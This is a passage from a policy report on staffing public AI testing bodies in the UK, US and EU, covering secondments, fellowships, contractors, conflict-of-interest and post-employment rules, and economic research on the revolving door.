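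## Secondments, fellowships and contractors

A body that cannot hire a frontier researcher may be able to borrow one from a university or company, take on a fellow whose salary a foundation pays, or buy the work from a contractor. Each arrangement avoids some of the limits on public pay and hiring but leaves the researcher with another employer or funder. The body therefore needs to know who employs and pays the researcher, what information they are allowed to see, and where they will work afterwards.

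### American mobility assignments

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits, but not from companies. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* sets out the terms. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. The researcher must have spent at least 90 days in a career job with the home employer, and the written agreement should guarantee a return to that job or a comparable one. Students employed as research assistants are not eligible.

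A secondment from a university can avoid the federal pay ceiling if it is arranged as a "detail". Someone who takes a temporary federal appointment gets the federal rate for the job, but someone on a detail stays on the university's payroll at their normal salary, and the agency repays all, some or none of it. A professor earning $260,000 could therefore work at the US center without a pay cut, although the center's highest advertised salary is $197,200. If the center repaid three-quarters of the professor's salary, it would pay $195,000 a year and the university would pay $65,000.

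GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) examined how four departments and agencies used these assignments. Borrowed staff made up less than 1% of their civilian workforces in any year. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began only 33 assignments in five years. One brought in a manager for AI programmes whose work, DARPA officials said, led to major innovations in voice recognition. They also told GAO that the agency's own salary limits were among the biggest barriers to borrowing more people. NASA found that some universities could not afford their share of the cost.

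Officials liked the scheme's speed. They usually arranged assignments through existing collaborations or professional contacts instead of advertising them. This has the same drawback as AISI's exceptions to open competition. OPM also tells agencies not to offer borrowed staff permanent jobs, so even an excellent researcher normally returns to their home organisation.

Researchers employed by universities may not be independent of AI developers. When agencies calculate a professor's academic pay, OPM's guidance lets them include some consulting income that the professor has to give up. The government could therefore end up replacing fees from an AI company, and a scrutiny body would need to know who the client was before giving the professor a model to test.

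### Guest researchers and PREP

The US center, CAISI, can also use the guest programmes of its parent institute, NIST. In December 2025 CAISI invited experts to register for federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements or collaborations with nonprofits. Guest researchers work alongside NIST staff while another organisation sponsors them. NIST accepts employees of for-profit companies, so a developer's employee could qualify. Foreign researchers have a separate programme that lets them stay on their home institution's payroll.

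NIST's guest researchers have narrower access than they would need to test frontier models. The *Domestic Associate Agreement* (2015) bars guests from projects that may involve another organisation's trade secrets, unless NIST approves an explicit exception. That rule would almost certainly cover an unreleased model. NIST's *Guest Researchers* (2009) adds that the programme makes research results public, and that anyone who wants confidentiality may need a different kind of agreement. These terms are better suited to research on improving test methods than to testing models before release.

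Under NIST's Professional Research Experience Program (PREP), NIST provides the money and a university employs the researcher. NIST's *PREP FAQs* lists undergraduates, postdoctoral researchers and faculty among those eligible. Participants work at NIST as guests, not as federal employees.

PREP could in principle bring in a strong academic, but a post advertised for NIST's AI evaluation programmes in April 2026 was much more junior. George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* (2026) specified a bachelor's degree in social science or a related subject, and the work included analysing public comments and reviewing legislation. A similar post paid $40,000 to $60,000, according to STEM Fellowship's *Assistant Research Scientist*. People in these posts can save NIST's scientists a lot of time, but they cannot replace frontier researchers.

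### Secondments in Brussels and London

The European Commission's rules on borrowing staff are strictest for people employed by private companies. Under its *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008), a seconded national expert normally comes from a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation. The Commission can accept someone from a university or nonprofit research organisation case by case. Borrowing someone from a company requires an exceptional decision by the commissioner responsible for personnel.

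A seconded expert's home employer continues to pay their salary, and the Commission may add a living allowance. The first secondment lasts between six months and two years, and renewals can take the total to four years, or exceptionally six. Experts assist permanent and temporary staff but cannot hold management posts, and only the Commission can approve the results of their work. These rules limit what a biased expert could do, but an official without the same knowledge might approve a flawed test because nothing looked wrong.

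Another limitation is that some secondments are better suited to recruiting policy officials than people who have trained large models. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2025) offered 24 months in the AI Office unit that promotes AI innovation. The Commission sought candidates with knowledge of AI policy, markets and public funding procedures, and they had to apply through their country's diplomatic mission.

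AISI has published much less about its terms. In its 2025 advert for a research director, it asked for a commitment of at least 12 months and said it might be able to support secondments. In a July 2026 advert, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, it warned that benefits might differ for secondees. Neither advert makes clear who would pay a secondee, whether a developer's employee could apply, or which companies' models that person could see.

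According to a 2024 AISI advert copied by the job site Jobijoba, civil servants could join only on loan, and staff of accredited public bodies only on secondment. AISI seems to prefer to hire its higher-paid staff directly, since none of its entries on the Civil Service Commission's 2025 list was a secondee.

### Fellowships and their funders

Fellowships can provide public offices with technical staff at little or no cost. TechCongress, an American nonprofit, places technologists in congressional offices for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The host office directs the work and decides what the fellow may see. Afterwards, fellows can stay in government, join a policy organisation or go to a company.

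The argument over who pays for fellows became public in October 2023, when Politico reported that Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving that also funds Resolution. Critics feared that Horizon's fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to hypothetical catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. They also thought that strict licensing rules, which some people in the funder's circle supported, would favour the largest developers. Horizon replied that it did not select fellows for their views and that its funders did not direct the fellows' work.

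That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association offered a similar defence, saying that the companies did not control the fellows. An important difference is that the companies would be directly subject to any law the senators wrote, while a foundation's interest is usually in the policy itself.

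The replies deal with direct instructions, but a funder can influence policy without giving any. If it pays for ten fellows who study catastrophic risk and none who study tax, the host offices will know more about catastrophic risk. A fellow may also hope to work later for an organisation that depends on the same funder. It is hard to say how much this matters because there seems to be no study comparing fellows' advice with that of other staff in the same jobs.

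In Britain, Meta gave the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, $1 million for a fellowship that placed AI engineers in government. Fellows joined AISI's parent department on secondment from British employers, and the scheme repaid the employers up to £85,000 a year of each fellow's salary, according to C2D3's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025). That would be enough to pay many academics in full, but an employer paying £250,000, the lowest salary in the Anthropic adverts discussed earlier, would have had to cover the other £165,000 itself.

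Fellows on this scheme built software tools for government. A fellowship to test AI models would be more sensitive, because Meta develops models itself. A scrutiny body could accept money for testers more safely if several funders paid into one pool and the body chose both the testers and what they worked on.

### Companies in the US Tech Force

The US Tech Force, which the government launched in December 2025, gives companies a much larger role, according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025). By November 2026 it had 500 engineers, about half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

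Most places are meant for people early in their careers, whom the government employs directly. Partner companies offer them training and help former members find private-sector jobs, according to OPM. The companies also nominate their own employees for temporary government service. One partner, Scale AI, supplies training data to developers.

The harder cases are the 100 or more managers the government planned to recruit from over twenty companies, including OpenAI and xAI. They can take leave from their companies, draw a government salary and keep company shares they have not yet fully earned, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). Kupor, who runs OPM, defended the arrangement in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026) as a way to reach the 98% of American workers outside the federal government. He argued that almost nobody would come if they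 had to forfeit those shares.

Kupor is probably right about recruitment. But Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, asked which employer such a person would be more loyal to. The government's answer relies on recusal. Federal law already bars officials from matters in which they or their employer have a financial interest. OPM asked the Justice Department (2026) to assume that Tech Force members would recuse themselves from anything affecting their original company, and the department ruled on deferred pay without examining how recusal would work.

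Recusal is easier for someone modernising a benefits website than for a model tester. If a secondee from OpenAI finds a serious flaw in an Anthropic model, the finding helps OpenAI even though the secondee never tested an OpenAI model. Tech Force members mainly build and deploy technology, so a scrutiny body would need tighter rules if it copied the scheme.

### Buying evaluations

Contracts let a public body buy tests without recruiting the people who run them. The contractor employs the testers, who then go on to other clients, which may include developers. In 2023 AISI's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, worked with outside groups such as the security firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals (now METR).

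The EU AI Office plans to use outside testers. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into six contracts. Five covered risks, including cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical and biological weapons. The sixth was for software to test AI agents.

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of experts who advise the Office and can alert it to dangerous models. The panel has up to 60 members, who keep their outside jobs. They must be independent of AI providers and publish a declaration of their interests. The Commission can appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and can require the developer to give access. The arrangement could suit academics who would not move to Brussels, though a part-time adviser has less time than an employee to read hundreds of pages of a model's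 working.

A public body that hires contractors still needs people who can specify and judge the work. Suppose a finance ministry pays a contractor to find out how often a model gets tax estimates right. The model answers 49 of 50 simple questions and 5 of 10 hard ones correctly, so the contractor reports an accuracy of 90%. But if 80% of the ministry's real questions are hard, the model will be right only about 60% of the time. The contractor reported the results honestly, but the ministry should have ordered a test with the same share of hard questions as its real work.

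The buyer must also be able to check a sample of the work. If the contractor has marked 10% of the answers wrongly, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one mistake. Rechecking that many takes little work, but the person doing it must be able to recognise a mistake. The contract also has to give the buyer the model's full outputs and the instructions used in the test, and somebody has to know to ask for them before signing.

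According to Pisonero Hernández, cybersecurity is a particularly common background among the AI Office's safety staff. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission department that the Office belongs to. The Office can therefore probably judge a contractor's cyber tests better than the contractor's work on biological weapons.

### The arrangements compared

The table shows the usual terms. AISI's secondments are missing because the institute has not published enough of theirs.

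| Arrangement | Employer | Who pays | Access | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mobility assignment | University, other government or nonprofit | Home employer; agency may repay some or all | Depends on the assignment, within federal ethics law | Back to home employer |
| NIST guest researcher | University, company or other sponsor | Usually the home employer | No outside trade secrets without an exception | Usually back to home employer |
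| PREP researcher | University | NIST, through the university | Same guest rules | No federal job promised |
| EU seconded national expert | Usually a public administration | Home employer; Commission may add an allowance | What the duties require, after a conflict check | Usually back to home employer |
| Congressional fellow | Varies by scheme | Foundations or companies | Host office decides | Government, policy groups or industry |
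| Tech Force manager | Government, while on leave from a company | Government, plus deferred company pay | Expected to avoid own company's affairs | Company job, if they return |
| Evaluation contractor | Contractor | Public body | Depends on contract and developer | Other clients |

### Choosing between a developer and a university

A secondee from a developer would probably know more about current training methods than an academic would. That knowledge is valuable to AISI if developers do not share those methods with it. But the secondee's duty of confidentiality to the developer might cover exactly the details AISI wants, and the knowledge becomes outdated during the secondment. An academic may never have trained a frontier model but could be just as good at designing experiments and analysing results.

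Repaying a senior Anthropic salary in full for two years would cost £610,000, based on the £305,000 midpoint of the range used earlier. Over the same period, an academic on £80,000, an invented but ordinary figure, would cost £160,000. AISI could offer the developer £145,000 a year, the top of its own ordinary scale, but the developer would then be paying the other £160,000 a year of a public tester's salary.

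Independence is the strongest reason to prefer an academic to a secondee from a developer. Suppose AISI divides its testing equally among five developers. A secondee from one of them would have to avoid that company's models and could do only 80% of the work. The other four might also refuse to show unreleased models to a competitor's employee, and AISI could not insist because it relies on voluntary access. The secondee could then do no pre-release testing. An academic without ties to developers could test all five companies' models.

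A scrutiny body should usually borrow testers from universities, after asking about their grants and consulting work. It could still use a developer's secondee for jobs that don't require access to a rival's model, such as teaching staff how to run large experiments or building testing software that other people then check.

### Safeguards in writing

Written rules are strongest where secondees count as public officials. Staff on US mobility assignments are covered by criminal conflict-of-interest law, and some must disclose their finances. In the EU, the expert and the home employer must both confirm in writing before the secondment begins that they know of no conflict with the intended duties, and they must report any later change.

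In 2017 the National Science Foundation's inspector general found that the agency, which borrows many academics, needed better controls on their conflicts of interest. GAO later recommended that OPM collect complete data on mobility assignments across the government. OPM disagreed, so nobody knows how many borrowed staff there are or how many have had to recuse themselves from a decision.

Some of the Tech Force's protections are still promises. Kupor said that OPM would keep recruits from companies out of some sensitive roles, such as those involving procurement decisions (Fortune, 2026). *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier for members to stay in government. The bill might make jobs at partner companies less attractive, but it would not stop a manager on leave from returning to one.

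AISI could fill the gap in its own terms fairly easily. For every secondee who tests models, it could publish the details that the Civil Service Commission already lists for some highly paid secondees. It could also name the secondee's home employer, the share of salary that employer pays and the companies whose models the secondee may not see.

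## Conflicts of interest on arriving and leaving

A researcher who resigns from a developer to take a permanent public job may still own the developer's shares, have close friends there and believe in its approach to safety. A public body can ask about these ties before it makes an offer. A tester's hope of working for a developer later is harder to deal with, because it may form only after the tester has joined and nobody has to record it.

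Conflicts from arriving and leaving could affect the same piece of work. Suppose a tester finds that a model changes its tax estimate when the question hints at the number the minister wants. If the tester owns shares in the developer, they have a financial reason to call the fault minor. The same is true if they have a job interview there next month, and making them sell their shares would not remove that conflict.

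### What a recruit has to declare, avoid or sell

A person who discloses an interest tells the employer about it but keeps it. Recusal keeps the person out of decisions the interest could affect, and divestment removes the interest, usually by sale. The EU's Staff Regulations start with disclosure. Before hiring someone, an institution must examine whether they have a personal interest that could impair their independence.

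In the United States, a federal criminal law (18 U.S.C. 208) bars executive branch employees from working personally and substantially on a particular matter that they know would affect their own finances. The ban also applies if they know the matter would affect the finances of their spouse, a minor child, an outside organisation they serve or an employer with whom they are negotiating a job. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful breach. An agency can waive the ban in writing if it judges the interest too small to affect the employee's work. Federal regulations also exempt small holdings of publicly traded shares. This exemption has covered Anthropic shares only since the company went public in November 2026.

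Recusal works well at an agency that oversees thousands of companies. An SEC examiner with shares in one company can inspect another, and a colleague can easily take over the first. Recusal is harder at AI testing bodies, which deal with perhaps five leading developers and recruit from those same companies.

Suppose a body has four specialists in biological weapons, two who used to work at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, and each assessment needs three. If none of them works on their former employer's models, the body can test models from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But only two are available for an OpenAI model, so the body can't test models from the company that supplied the most recruits.

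Conflicts can also arise in general work, because Section 208 covers decisions about a small, identifiable group of companies as well as decisions about a single firm. If the US center wrote a testing standard for frontier developers, a researcher with shares in one of them would probably have to stand aside. A director with such shares could hardly do the job, since the budget, the choice of tests and the pass marks affect every developer.

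A small testing body should usually require researchers to sell shares that create a conflict of interest. American tax law makes this easier for federal employees. Under section 1043 of the tax code, those who must sell an asset to avoid a conflict can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate before the sale. If they receive one and put the proceeds into Treasury securities or approved diversified funds within 60 days, they owe no tax on the capital gain until they sell the new investment.

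For example, a researcher might own shares worth $2 million that cost almost nothing. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, the tax on selling them would be up to $476,000. With a certificate, the researcher can reinvest the whole $2 million. The relief does not cover income tax on shares received as pay, and part-time advisers whom the government classes as "special government employees" cannot use it.

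Tax relief doesn't compensate researchers for the gains they miss if the share price rises after they sell. A researcher who sells £1 million of shares that then double in value misses a gain of £1 million, about five times the £191,000 estimated earlier as the cost of a senior researcher's two years at AISI. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell, because the owner may need the company's permission as well as a buyer. Until the sale goes through, the body has to rely on recusal.

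Selling financial holdings does not remove friendships and loyalties. A body can limit their influence by fixing the pass mark before testing begins and having someone from a different background check the result. These precautions are worth taking with every tester, since an academic may also have friends at a developer.

### Ian Hogarth's Anthropic shares

The best-known sale was by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic who became chair of AISI's forerunner in June 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that he would sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (large general-purpose models) or tools to make them safer.

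Sarah Munby (2023), the most senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, told a House of Lords committee that she and Hogarth had gone through his direct and indirect holdings and signed a joint statement, but that the statement was too commercially sensitive to publish. A later register, the department's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, names the companies. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Faculty, although the department considered Faculty outside the taskforce's scope. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in a fifth company, Stability AI.

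Hogarth sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, not their value on the day of the sale. This was a sensible precaution, because otherwise his decisions as chair could have raised the price he received.

The Star put Anthropic's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put it at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the company's first day of trading, 19 November 2026. Hogarth's shares would not have risen by the same factor of about 440. Anthropic has diluted older shares since 2023 by issuing many new ones to investors and staff, so each old share represents a smaller part of the company.

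The register doesn't give the size of Hogarth's stake, so the cost to him of selling is unknown. A hypothetical $100,000 stake would have grown to about $44 million without dilution, or about $22 million if new shares had halved the original investors' portion of the company. Months before the flotation, Hogarth told the New York Times that selling had been "expensive" but right.

Hogarth still had conflicts of interest after selling his own shares. He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, and agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within AISI's scope. He also agreed to stay out of AISI purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass on confidential information. These terms are reasonable for a chair with outside business interests, but a full-time tester should have fewer such interests.

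Hogarth's case is strong evidence that a committed person will accept a costly sale, but weaker evidence that researchers will, because he had a career as an investor to fall back on and a researcher's savings may be mostly shares in one developer.

### Collin Burns and the US center

Selling shares does not help a recruit when the objection is to their former employer. This may be why Collin Burns, who came from Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, lasted only days as director of the US center in April 2026.

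Accounts differ on why Burns lost the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still in the process of joining. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes this to his ties to the company and says he lasted four days, though it may be relying on the same reporting.

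The political explanation fits the timing. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. But no official has publicly confirmed that this dispute was why Burns had to leave.

Conflict-of-interest rules would have restricted Burns without requiring his removal. He would have had to sell any Anthropic shares or avoid matters affecting them. A separate federal ethics rule generally bars new employees from working on matters involving a former employer for a year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. The agency can authorise an exception when its need for the employee outweighs that concern. Without an exception, somebody else would have had to oversee every test of an Anthropic model, which is a serious limitation for a director.

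The White House's reported decision to remove Burns looks much more like a political choice than an application of conflict rules. None of the published accounts mentions a breach of the rules or an objection from an ethics official, and the same administration planned to let managers from OpenAI and xAI keep company shares they had not yet earned while they served in the Tech Force. The decision is still defensible, because the director negotiates with developers and a government in a dispute with one of them may want someone it fully trusts. But it may also put off researchers at any developer that could fall out with the government, because they have no way to resolve such a dispute before applying.

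### Britain's rules on leaving

British civil servants need permission for some jobs they take after leaving. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover senior civil servants for two years and more junior staff for one, or exceptionally two. AISI's technical staff are probably in the junior group, since even Level 7 has a base salary of only £74,605.

Junior staff have to apply for permission only in certain circumstances, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer in the previous two years or have seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Someone who had tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Google would almost certainly need permission to join Anthropic, and should not accept the offer until they have it.

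The department can approve the job, impose a waiting period, ban the person from lobbying the government, or keep them out of part of the new employer's business. These conditions can last up to two years from the person's last day. Under Cabinet Office guidance, which treats unpaid and academic jobs as less risky, the department may call a job unsuitable if no condition would deal with the risk. A tester should therefore find it easier to leave for a university than for a developer.

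The guidance also expects people not to work in a sector for which they had regulatory or commercial responsibility. That could keep a regulator's testers out of AI companies altogether, but AISI is not a regulator. Another provision helps applicants returning to a former profession. A former DeepMind researcher could therefore get permission more easily than an academic who had never worked for a developer, even though the researcher has stronger ties to industry.

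Until 13 October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the jobs that ministers and the most senior officials could take after leaving government. Its work on officials at director general level and above then passed to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment (*Advising on exits*, 2025). Former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards. Departments still handle the vast majority of applications themselves.

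The change therefore makes little difference to an ordinary tester. The Cabinet Office, as the parent department, presumably decides on applications from AISI's staff. Departments publish their advice only for senior civil servants. If a dozen testers moved to developers next year, the public might not find out what conditions they had accepted.

ACOBA's advice on Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, shows how officials judge whether old information still matters. Its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* said that he had not had access to government information for 14 months, so what he knew was less likely to be current, but that it was hard to show that all of it was obsolete. Sunak confirmed that his work for Anthropic would not include advice on specific UK policy.

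### American and European rules on leaving

American law mainly restricts what former officials say to the government on an employer's behalf. Under 18 U.S.C. 207, they may never try to influence the government for someone else on a matter involving specific parties if they worked on it personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were merely under their responsibility in their final year in government. Senior officials also may not lobby their former agency about anything for one year.

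A tester at the US center could join OpenAI immediately after leaving. The tester could not represent OpenAI to the government about a test they had worked on, but section 207 would generally let them advise colleagues behind the scenes, as long as they kept government secrets. The one-year ban starts at a basic salary of about $197,200 in 2026. That is roughly the top of the center's advertised range, which includes local supplements that do not count towards the threshold, so the ban would not apply to most of its researchers.

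Section 208 does more to address conflicts before testers leave, because it applies as soon as a tester begins negotiating for a job with a developer. It does not cover a tester who hopes for an offer but has not spoken to anyone.

Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations requires former officials to report any new occupation they plan to start within two years of leaving. If it is related to their work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. The institution has 30 working days to decide, and no reply by then counts as approval. Former senior officials are also, in principle, banned for 12 months from lobbying their old institution about matters they were responsible for. Article 16 also covers contract agents, who include many of the AI Office's specialists.

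| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Business Appointment Rules | 18 U.S.C. 207 | Staff Regulations, Article 16 |
| Period for an ordinary tester | Usually one year | Permanent for matters they worked on | Two years |
| Can it delay or prevent a job with a developer? | Yes, through a waiting period or advice that the job is unsuitable | No, it limits contact with government | Yes, the institution can forbid it |
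| Who applies it | The tester's department | Prosecutors and courts | The former institution |

### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

All these rules are written for people who leave one job before starting the next. Matt Clifford planned to hold two jobs at once. He had advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. ARIA funds research and does not test models, so his case is only analogous to one at a scrutiny body.

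Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, according to a letter from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026). They assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and in August the department's interim top official agreed safeguards that would let him remain chair of ARIA. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA would protect any information that could help the company.

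Anthropic announced Clifford's appointment on 2 September. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that he would be managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the company defended the arrangement by saying ARIA's executives would continue to make purchasing and programme spending decisions, and Clifford would avoid anything involving Anthropic.

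This was a serious argument, because Clifford had declared the job before starting it, the department had reviewed it, and a chair does not normally choose which scientists receive grants. ARIA would also have kept the person who had chaired it since 2022.

Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that the two roles created "a clear conflict of interest", because much of ARIA's research involved AI. She asked whether the government would consider any conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. A chair also learns which fields an agency may fund next, which is valuable to a company even if the chair takes no part in the funding decisions.

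Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, four days after the announcement. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. In their letters, the MPs asked how the department had cleared the arrangement, but did not accuse him of misusing information. The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) also requested the assessments.

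He agreed to stay under stricter terms until 6 November while the government began looking for a successor. He now had to avoid decisions about the wider AI sector that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks and could not agree any partnership with Anthropic. The last condition protected ARIA's independence, but the agency had to give up possible research partnerships because of its chair's other job.

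In the letter, McDonald expressed confidence in the safeguards and promised a review of the department's procedures, but did not identify any conflict too serious for recusal. Part-time chairs often have other work, so a ban on all outside jobs would be excessive. A narrower rule could require them to resign before lobbying governments for a company with a large interest in the body's work.

Some critics would have objected even if Clifford had resigned first. In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, Darling (2026) complains that British start-ups will now compete against a well-connected lobbyist who was supposed to champion them. This objection concerns where Clifford went and what he knew, so only a waiting period or a ban on lobbying would address it.

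### How long a tester should have to wait

The best argument for a long cooling-off period is that it could affect testers' behaviour before they leave. A job with a developer is less tempting if it can't begin for two years, though evidence from other regulators is needed to show whether officials do favour future employers. The wait also gives confidential information time to go out of date. This matters especially at AISI, where developers share unreleased models voluntarily. Google might share less if AISI's testers could join Anthropic the week after they left.

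Opponents of a long wait argue that it would deter applicants, who know the rules in advance. Someone planning to serve for two years may refuse if the rule will keep them away from frontier work for another two. It would most deter the researchers developers want to hire, because those with no prospect of a developer's job lose nothing by accepting. It would also delay the return of people who could improve safety inside the companies.

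Suppose a senior researcher leaves AISI for an Anthropic job paying £305,000, the midpoint used earlier, or about £173,000 a year in take-home pay. If the researcher had to wait a year without pay, the total cost of a two-year tour would rise from £191,000 to about £364,000. A university or nonprofit job in the meantime would reduce the loss, but the researcher would still spend that year away from the newest models.

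AISI could pay people while they wait to join a developer. By the earlier estimate, a body with 100 posts and two-year stays has about 44 leavers a year. If a quarter of them went to developers and AISI paid each one £125,000 for a year's wait, this would cost about £1.4 million, or 2% of its budget. Under the British rules, departments should first look for other government work for the person, and can then consider compensation after consulting the Cabinet Office.

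British officials have disagreed about how to change the rules. Pat McFadden, the minister who announced ACOBA's abolition, said the old system was "too slow and puts people off government roles" (Civil Service World, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, wanted simpler, stronger rules and more commitment from departments (Markson, 2025, *The end of Acoba*). The two positions are compatible, because a department could decide quickly and still impose a firm condition.

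For most testers, a paid wait of three to six months seems better than one or two years. If 12 months covers three generations of frontier models, as Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords, six months covers one or two, and much of what the tester knew about unreleased models will be public by then. Someone who has seen a developer's longer-term plans may need to wait longer. A two-year ban on lobbying former colleagues would barely affect most researchers, because developers hire them to do research. It would affect a director or chair much more, because their contacts in government may be the main reason a developer offers them a job.

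## What research shows about the revolving door

Cooling-off periods are based on the idea that officials treat a company more gently if they hope to work for it. Economists have tested this on patent examiners, financial regulators and credit-rating analysts, whose decisions leave much fuller records than AI tests do. They found favouritism in some settings and better work in others, and several studies found signs of both.

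### What each hypothesis predicts

According to the capture hypothesis, officials go easy on the firms that might hire them. An official may do this without a secret deal, simply to avoid annoying someone they will soon ask for a job. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. With the revolving door, both sides can learn what to expect by watching what happened to earlier officials. Researchers therefore have to look for patterns in officials' decisions.

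The skill hypothesis instead assumes that firms hire former officials for their expertise. If so, officials who want to leave have a reason to learn more and to do work that shows what they know.

| Evidence | Capture hypothesis | Skill hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about a future employer | More lenient than decisions about other firms | No more lenient |
| Other work by people who later leave | No better than their colleagues' | Better than their colleagues' |
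| Years when industry is hiring | Favouritism grows | Effort and accuracy rise |
| Officials whom firms choose to hire | Those who were lenient to them | Those who were good at the job |

A tester hoping for a job with a developer might work harder than anyone else for two years and still describe that developer's fault as minor. Firms may also hire the most able officials, who would have done better work than their colleagues even without the prospect of an outside job. Researchers have to separate ability from effort before they can credit the revolving door with any improvement.

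### Patent examiners

The best evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where many examiners leave for the law firms that file patent applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links about 1.02 million applications from late 2001 to 2015 with the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

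Their method rules out two innocent explanations, that an examiner is generous to everybody and that a firm files unusually good applications. In an invented example, an examiner grants 70% of applications from most firms and 80% of those from Firm A, which later hires the examiner. Other examiners grant 63% from most firms and 65% from Firm A. Firm A has an advantage of 10 percentage points with its future employee and 2 points with other examiners, and the 8-point difference suggests favouritism. The office allocates applications roughly at random within each specialist unit, so examiners can't help a firm just by picking its easiest cases.

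With controls for both examiner and firm, patent examiners' grant rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them, or about 12.6% more patents. With fewer controls, the gap was up to 11.9 points. Examiners' grant rate was also 5 points higher for firms that never hired them but were in the same postal district as the one that did, which suggests that examiners were trying to please several possible employers.

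The favouritism averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in strong years. Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they tended to find work, while those who stayed at the office did not. The examiners had chosen their universities before they decided any applications, so it is hard to argue that they favoured a firm only because its good applications had made them want to work there.

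Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a rough sign of lower quality. But overall, patents granted by examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that the examiners who left may have made better decisions except when a future or possible employer was involved.

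The study cannot show what would happen if examiners could not join law firms, and Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against treating it as a case for a ban. Patent examiners also have unusual freedom, because they make decisions individually and their supervisors' approval is mostly a formality. A testing body whose staff work in teams might have less favouritism.

### Lawyers at the SEC

SEC lawyers showed almost the opposite pattern. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) covers 336 of them and the 284 civil cases they worked on about misleading company accounts from 1990 to 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms.

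*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014 manuscript) measured how tough SEC lawyers were by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. When a lawyer's future employer was at the 75th percentile for experience of SEC cases rather than in the middle of the range, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely.

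These law firms had good reason to value tough prosecutors, because their clients needed people who knew how the SEC built a strong case. An AI developer has less reason to reward strict enforcement, because it is the company being examined and does not earn fees from defending others.

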